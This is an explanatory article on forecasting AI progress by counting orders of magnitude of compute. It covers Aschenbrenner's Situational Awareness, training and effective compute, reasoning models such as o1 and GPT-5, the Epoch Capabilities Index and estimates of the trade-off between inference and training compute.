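# Counting AI progress in orders of magnitude after reasoning models and inference scaling

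## How compute was counted before reasoning models

Counting orders of magnitude is a method for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster estimates how many times the computation behind the best AI models has grown tenfold, looks at how much more capable the models became, and assumes that further tenfold increases will bring similar gains. In the best-known example, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded from such a count that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Three months later OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Much of the improvement in these models came from kinds of computation that Aschenbrenner's total did not include.

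### Tokens, training and FLOP

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers build a model in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most relevant here, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each mistake the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training refines the pretrained model, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After training, each use of the finished model is called inference.

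All of these stages use compute, which researchers measure in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition. The totals are so large that researchers usually write them in shorthand, in which 3e23 means a 3 followed by 23 zeros.

There are two main ways to estimate a training run's FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group whose figures Aschenbrenner used, sets out both. The preferred one is to count the operations. Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so that

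training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took 3e23 FLOP, which corresponds to a single pass through roughly 300 billion tokens. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30 to 50%. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

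Both methods need facts that companies have increasingly withheld. Most forecasts start from GPT-4, released in 2023, but Epoch AI had to estimate its compute from second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch classes the estimate as "speculative", which means its 90% confidence interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction.

### Why forecasters count in tens

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and the number of OOMs in any growth factor is its base-10 logarithm. The reason for using this scale is an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

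L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below. The remaining letters are constants fitted to data. If a developer multiplies N by ten, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^α, whether the model goes from one billion parameters to ten billion or from a hundred billion to a trillion. The third term depends on D in the same way. Cutting the loss above E by a given proportion therefore takes the same multiple of compute each time, while each further fixed amount of compute reduces the loss by less.

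Working in OOMs also makes different kinds of growth easy to combine, because multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. Suppose a developer buys three times as many chips and finds algorithms that make each operation three times as useful. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Each factor of three is 0.48 OOM, which forecasters round to half an OOM, so the two add up to about one OOM. The rounding makes little difference for a single ninefold gain, but over four in a row it turns growth of about 6,600 times into 10,000 times.

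### Effective compute

The second factor in that example is more abstract than the first. An algorithm counts as three times better if it reaches the same performance with a third of the compute. A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms since some reference date.

Ho and colleagues measured this by letting the N and D of the scaling law grow exponentially with the calendar year, as though each parameter and token became more valuable over time. They fitted the resulting equation to about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 0.43 OOM a year (0.25 to 0.8). Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had earlier applied a similar method to image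 recognition and found that effective compute doubled every nine months, or 0.4 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner took his algorithmic rate from these two lines of work and rounded it up to 0.5 OOM a year.

Such a rate is less certain to hold over a few years. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms alone, and Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of that size directly. They also suspected that some innovations help only in large models, and later experiments support this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from November 2025, attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 compute levels, in logarithmic terms, to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. The total gain was far lower at small scales. On this evidence, a steady half OOM a year is an average over rare jumps,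 and the four years covered by a forecast may or may not include one.

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining. They explicitly excluded what they call post-training enhancements, such as chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step), better fine-tuning and the use of search.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner attributed progress to three drivers. The first is physical compute, which he put at about 0.5 OOM of growth a year. This is faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, which delivered perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs in a decade. He credited most of the faster growth to investment. The second driver is algorithmic efficiency, also at about 0.5 OOM a year. The third is "unhobbling", his term for changes that release abilities a model already has but cannot apply, such as letting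 it reason on a scratchpad or use tools.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers data up to May 2024, gives a faster rate for the first driver, 4 to 5 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. His algorithmic rate was slightly high and his hardware rate slightly low, so both sets of figures add up to about one OOM a year.

For the past, he used Epoch AI's estimates for three OpenAI models:

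| Model | Estimated training compute | Growth over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4e21 FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3e23 FLOP | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

He put the growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (The lowest GPT-4 figure in the table would make it 2,000 times.) He added 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic progress. Four years at half an OOM a year would give 2, but perhaps only two years should count, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI said that it had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. He used prices as a rough cross-check, since GPT-4 cost about as much per token at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, despite being a much better model. Together, the gains from compute and algorithms come to 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute.

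He then did the same calculation for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He thought physical compute would very likely grow by another 2 OOMs, with a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and could plausibly grow by 3, with one costing more than $100 billion. He expected algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2.

| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
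| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | no figure (base model to chatbot) | no figure (chatbot to agent) |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner gave the example that if GPT-4 had taken three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same quality in about a minute. His annual rates, half an OOM from each of two drivers, add up to 4 OOMs over four years, slightly below his best guess of 5. To reach 5 with 2 OOMs from algorithms, physical compute has to contribute 3, the top of his range, which means the $100 billion cluster.

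### From five OOMs to "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner used a comparison with schooling to turn a total in OOMs into a forecast of what models would be able to do. He compared GPT-2, which could barely count to five, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students on standard exams, to a smart high-schooler. He reasoned that if about 5 OOMs had produced this improvement, another 5 should produce a similar one, probably taking models past people with PhDs and the best experts in a field. Meanwhile, he expected further unhobbling to turn the chatbot into an agent, a system that can work on a project by itself for weeks.

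He defined AGI as a system that could "fully automate my or my friends' job", meaning the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is a higher bar than being a very good chatbot. Robotics could come later, and he expected law and regulation to slow adoption in fields such as medicine. He chose AI research as the test because he believed that models able to do it would quickly solve the remaining problems.

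The comparison with schooling is the least supported step in this argument. The scaling law is a measured relation between compute and prediction error, whereas Aschenbrenner assigned the three school levels after the fact and himself called the comparison flawed. He did have some evidence that abilities, like loss, follow compute. OpenAI had found a regular trend in coding performance across six OOMs once it chose a suitable metric, and Epoch AI calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. This evidence makes it reasonable to expect better models from more compute, but it does not show how much better they will be at a researcher's job. The baseline is also a problem, because GPT-2 was a bare text predictor, while GPT-4 reached the public as a chatbot after extensive post-training. Effective compute alone therefore did not produce the progress from preschool to high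 school.

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explained why he gave so much weight to the current decade. He had once spread his expectations widely over future dates because he thought it presumptuous to single out any ten-year period. He came to think that the uncertainty is instead about how many OOMs AGI requires, and a decade that passes through many OOMs is more likely to reach that number. He expected more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s and a much slower pace after the early 2030s, because by then spending would approach what companies and economies can afford, chips would already be fully specialised for AI, and most of the available research talent would already work in the field. On this reasoning, the most likely year for AGI is in the late 2020s, but if the build-up ends without it, the wait could be long.

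### The warning about data

Aschenbrenner wrote that "the error bars are large", and the risk he discussed at most length was a shortage of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but much of that is spam or repetition, and simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Developers can reuse text, though he cited research in which the benefit fell to almost nothing after about 16 passes. This matters because the term B/D^β in the scaling law cannot shrink unless D grows, no matter how many parameters a developer adds. He wrote that without something new, progress would level off despite the investment, and he saw a "very real chance" of that.

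He expected the laboratories to find a way around the problem. He compared pretraining to skimming a difficult textbook very fast, whereas a student reads slowly, argues with classmates and works through exercises until the material makes sense. He hoped for methods closer to the student's, including synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and reinforcement learning. His precedent was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human experts and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He thought a similar success could do more than continue the old trend, so the data problem widened his error bars in both directions.

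He listed other ways his forecast could be wrong. The long trends might break, or unhobbling might stall and leave expert chatbots that cannot do a colleague's job. Progress might also be faster than he expected and bring AGI before 2027.

### The driver without a number

The total of about 5 OOMs covers the first two drivers. Aschenbrenner never assigned a figure to the third, unhobbling. He wrote that it was hard to put on the same scale as the others, but he judged its gains to be at least roughly similar in size.

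He had plenty of partial figures. Human raters judged a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be as good as a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Chain of thought was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. An Epoch AI survey of techniques such as tool use and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, check and retry) estimated typical gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised the score to nearly 40%, all from the same pretraining run.

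Multiplying these figures would not give a meaningful total, because the 100-fold gain concerns what raters prefer and the tenfold gain concerns mathematics. Some of the techniques also overlap, since scaffolding often works by getting a model to reason in steps. And a technique that multiplies performance on one kind of task may do nothing for another, whereas a tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers the error across the whole range of text. Leaving the third driver out of the sum was defensible in June 2024, and it meant that the total measured only the growth of base models.

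Aschenbrenner placed the "test-time compute overhang" in this uncounted category. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He suggested that a model that could do so for millions of tokens might take on problems that occupy a person for months, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it to plan and to correct its own errors. He also gave a table for converting tokens into human working time, and a rough ratio, borrowed from a board game, for trading inference compute against training compute, but he included neither in his total.

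That passage describes reasoning models fairly closely. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training. The standard accounts did not count either of the newer sources. Ho and colleagues' efficiency rate excludes post-training by design, Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column of its database, and training FLOP by definition exclude the compute a model uses while answering.

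## Why pretraining compute stopped explaining the best models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1 on 12 September, compared it with GPT-4o, released four months earlier. On AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, the score rose from 51% to 77%, higher than that of the PhD experts OpenAI recruited to take the same test. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. Human raters preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involved language.

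Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude (OOM) a year at Aschenbrenner's rate, so four months adds about a third of an OOM. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 1.5 to 2 OOMs of physical compute alone.

### What the o1 charts measured

The post included two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME. One shows accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (RL), and the other shows it against the compute the finished model used to reason through its answers. In both, accuracy rises steadily along a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points.

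That regularity made the charts look like a new pair of scaling laws, but it also means that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warned that much of the excitement about such results came from misreading them. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o1 results* that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o got through in 30 minutes.

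Neither chart plots pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis can't show total compute either, because that would have required OpenAI to train many versions of o1 on unfinished pretraining runs. A forecaster who counted only pretraining would therefore have assigned the same compute total to every point on both charts.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

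OpenAI kept scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 without o1-style reasoning, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. It was a commercial disappointment. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded that as "a big disaster".

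GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Developers had typically used about a hundredth as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its illustration, a developer could match a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The figures are rough because they come from limited data and vary by benchmark.

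OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Scaling up post-training requires designing high-quality training tasks and running many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and some observers had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023.

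A later dataset, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts GPT-5 at about 6.6e25 FLOP, with an interval from 2e25 to 2e26, and GPT-4 at 2.1e25. OpenAI's flagship therefore gained about half an OOM of training compute in the 29 months between them. For GPT-4.5, tmychow's ratio implies about 2e26, and a LessWrong post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, implies 3e26 to 6e26. Other companies' releases followed a similar pattern, and the biggest runs were no longer producing the best models. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the same period.

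These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though training it took less.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be brief. By one estimate, developers were increasing reasoning-related training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at a hundredth of the compute budget would match the rest of the budget in less than a year, and further growth would then require a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of data or RL environments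 (the settings in which models practise tasks) proved worse than it expected.

GPT-6 has since appeared, but there is no public FLOP estimate to check the forecast against. Indirect evidence suggests a larger run. According to the tracking page *GPT 6*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in March 2026 that the company was training what he hoped would be the world's best model at its new site in Abilene, Texas. The page takes this model to be GPT-6, and Epoch AI had expected Abilene to be one of the clusters that would make larger runs possible.

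### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To compare compute with capability over several years, forecasters need a measure of capability that stays useful for that long. Most benchmarks don't, because models soon score close to 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining benchmarks into a single scale. It covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

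The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of benchmark results. Because some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, the fit can place models on the same scale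 even if they have no benchmark in common.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only in comparisons, such as whether one period's gain was larger than another's. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which developers can optimise for, and it reduces many skills to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

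The index is calculated without training compute or release dates, so any relation between them and the index is an empirical finding. Ho, Denain and colleagues first looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in size, and their capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The average slope is about 9 ECI points per OOM when converted to today's scale using the two anchor models, and the three generations range from 7 to 11.

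That relation largely disappears across companies and years. The compute figures below are from Epoch AI, except the GPT-4.5 figure, which is GPT-4's compute multiplied by tmychow's ratio.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7e25 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4e24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 4.0e24 | 140 |
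| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 (reasoning) | July 2025 | 5e26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150 |

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, used perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner did count, explain part of this. For example, DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, and it beat GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute.

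### Testing for an acceleration

If RL and inference compute added a new source of progress, capabilities should have improved faster once developers started using them. For its first test, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 that had set a new ECI record. The lines fit best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and two lines were preferred to one in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

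This result is suggestive at best. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and the test did not include a curve that bends smoothly upwards. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a closely related method to find a 1.95-fold acceleration in the spring of 2024, but that method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which progress was steady.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more demanding test. It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML results. The first curve is a straight line, the second is a line with one break, and the third fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curve upwards, and the steepest is a hyperbola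 that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the models released before a cutoff and measuring its prediction errors over the following six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not the exact shape of the speed-up. In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI result and estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6.

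The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. This benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers have been training for different conditions. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply because software can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

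Reasoning models alone do not easily explain the timing of the break. In the first test, the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1 came out. The method probably accounts for part of this early timing. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so a jump in the data makes the steeper line start too early. In the September 2026 update, the lines do not have to meet, and they are almost 5 points apart when the first reasoning models appear. Extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024.

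But non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster. Their best score rose by little more than a point between GPT-4's release and April 2024, and then by 10 points by the release of GPT-4.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was part of that rise, though its estimated training compute was only slightly above GPT-4's. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, because heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

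A more basic objection is that the acceleration may not be real. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that people design benchmarks around what current models can and cannot do. The jumps in the ECI and METR's measure might both be artefacts of that design, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of a real acceleration. Testing on later data does not resolve this, because the later scores come from the same kinds of benchmark.

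### Missing entries or a change of stage

If the acceleration is real, there are two ways to reconcile it with the small growth in training compute. One explanation is that total training FLOP is a poor guide to progress on its own, and RL and inference compute must be counted separately, each with its own rate of return. The other is that compute drives progress just as it did before, and developers have only moved it to the stage where an extra FLOP temporarily achieved the most. The second explanation implies that the fast period should end once RL takes up a large share of training, after which progress should again depend on how quickly the whole budget grows.

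GPT-4.5 is the main evidence that pretraining still works. tmychow estimated the return on pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and found that GPT-4.5 performed at or above the predicted level. On this account, developers chose smaller models because they had found cheaper improvements elsewhere. ECI scores broadly support tmychow's estimate, since GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 and one OOM of pretraining compute was worth about 9 points in the Llama models. However, two years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate should have been worth another OOM. GPT-4.5 falls short of the gain predicted from compute and algorithms together, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction.

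DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show why adding up the FLOP from every training stage is not enough. They share a pretraining run, and Epoch AI estimates that turning V3 into R1 took a further 6e23 FLOP, or 18% of V3's total. The score rose by almost 7 points. At the Llama rate, 18% more pretraining would have added less than one point. Part of the gain comes from R1's longer reasoning at inference, which no training total includes. In the second o1 chart, accuracy also rises without any further training. Moving compute between training stages cannot explain that result, so the count was missing at least inference compute.

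WeirdML provides weaker evidence that the stages are not interchangeable, because the recent gains, unlike those from pretraining, are clearest on tasks where software can grade the answers.

A slowdown would be the best evidence that only the stage had changed. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted one in 2026 or 2027, when RL would make up a sizeable part of compute spending. None had appeared by September 2026. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, extends to just under 166 points in mid-September, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra, the new leader, a score of 166. This fits both readings. RL and longer thinking may still have been producing gains with little extra compute, or OpenAI may have gone back to making progress through a much larger training run, as Epoch AI had forecast. Telling these apart would require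 a breakdown of GPT-6's compute by stage.

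## How inference compute trades against training compute

To combine training and inference compute in one total, a forecaster needs an exchange rate between them. In most published estimates, matching one extra order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute takes between 1 and 2 extra OOMs of inference compute. These estimates come from a board game, a handful of older techniques and one set of science questions. Newer measurements show that the benefit of extra inference differs greatly between tasks.

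### Ways to spend more at inference

For a given model, generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much inference compute. The simplest way to use more tokens is to write a longer chain of thought. A reasoning model that writes more intermediate steps can split a problem into parts, check its work and go back when it finds a mistake.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and select one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99%. More attempts help only if p is above zero and there is a way to recognise a correct answer, such as an automatic test for a computer program.

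Agents can use far more compute than either of these. An agent might run a program, read the error message, change the code and try again, hundreds of times. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run gets long, the software around it replaces the earlier steps with a summary.

### What the ratio means

The trade-off ratio is the number of OOMs of inference compute that give the same gain as one OOM of training compute, so a higher ratio means inference is a worse substitute for training. At a ratio of 1.5, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 32 times as much inference compute to perform equally well.

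If a benchmark score rises by a points for each OOM of training compute and by b points for each OOM of inference compute, the ratio is a/b. Both a and b can change with the model, the task or the amount of compute already in use, so an estimate of the ratio may not hold under other conditions.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains how developers can use the same ratio to divide their compute. If the ratio is r, increasing training compute by 1% lets a developer cut inference compute by about r% without losing performance. Total compute is lowest when the amount added to training equals the amount saved on inference, which happens when training compute is r times the inference compute for all users together. The best split is even at a ratio of 1, while training should get two-thirds at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 1, a developer that used 1 unit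 for training and 100 for inference could get the same performance with 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

### Estimates of the ratio

The most carefully controlled estimate comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more inference compute. Jones trained every network with trees of 64 positions, then tested some of them with trees of 1 to 512 positions and rated their strength from match results.

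On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the inference compute. One order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaced about 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute. This ratio held until the search had shrunk to a single position, the minimum. Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily, and suggested that this was because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

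The experiment varied training and inference compute directly, unlike later estimates for language models. But Hex suits search unusually well, because the rules are exact and every game has a clear winner. The networks were also so small that Jones could train one to play perfectly on the 9×9 board in under three hours on a single graphics card.

Villalobos and Atkinson, researchers working with Epoch AI, compared several techniques in 2023, including some for language models. For each, they estimated the most training compute a developer could exchange for inference compute, or the reverse. The last column of the table below divides the inference range by the training range.

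| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | about 1 |
| Many samples, expensive to check | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs | 1.5 |
| Many samples, cheap to check | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 2.0 |
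| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | |

Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that a developer could typically cut training compute by about 1 OOM by increasing inference compute by 1 to 2 OOMs. They offered this as a rule of thumb because the figures varied widely by technique and field. The figure of 6 OOMs depends on a long extrapolation that they advised readers to treat with scepticism.

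The empty row is the one most relevant to reasoning models. In 2023 a developer could choose whether to ask a model to reason step by step, but had no good way to vary how much it reasoned, so Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate a rate. Their range therefore leaves out the technique that became central a year later.

A newer estimate does include reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines published benchmark runs with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It groups models by training compute and averages the ten best scores in each group at various token budgets. It then estimates how many tokens each group needs to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions on which OpenAI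 had tested o1. Models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla miscalculates the difference as 1.4 OOMs. The larger number is 14.4 times the smaller one, which is 1.16 OOMs. The corrected ratio is about 1.2, almost exactly what Jones found in Hex.

The close match is probably a coincidence, because the GPQA figure is much less precise than it looks. Each band is half an OOM wide, so models from bands one OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs of training compute. That alone allows a ratio between 0.8 and 2.3. The comparison also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and each token takes more compute in a larger model. If the models with ten times the training compute had about three times as many parameters, the ratio in FLOP would be only about 0.7. There could also be an error in the other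 direction, because the bands mix models of different ages. If the models with more training compute were also newer, some of their advantage came from better algorithms.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) turned the earlier estimates into a formula for forecasters:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The factor of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4. It is based on results from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, which Forethought interprets as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining for each OOM of inference, so it is not new evidence. Forethought also warns against relying too heavily on the formula, because the benefit of inference depends on the task.

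### Aschenbrenner's four OOMs for three

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used Jones's board-game ratio. To convert tokens into working time, he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. Going from the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently to the millions that would cover months of work is an increase of 4 OOMs. He wrote that if language models behaved like Hex programs, this might be equivalent to 3 more OOMs of pretraining, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

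At Jones's ratio the exact answer is 3.3, which Aschenbrenner rounded down. Higher ratios give much less:

| Trade-off ratio | Pretraining equivalent of 4 OOMs of inference | As a multiple of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs | about 2,200 times |
| 1.5 | 2.7 OOMs | about 460 times |
| 2 | 2.0 OOMs | 100 times |

All three ratios are within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave, but the highest and lowest multiples differ by a factor of more than 20. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one OOM of effective compute a year, the four OOMs would be equivalent to between 2 and 3⅓ years of progress.

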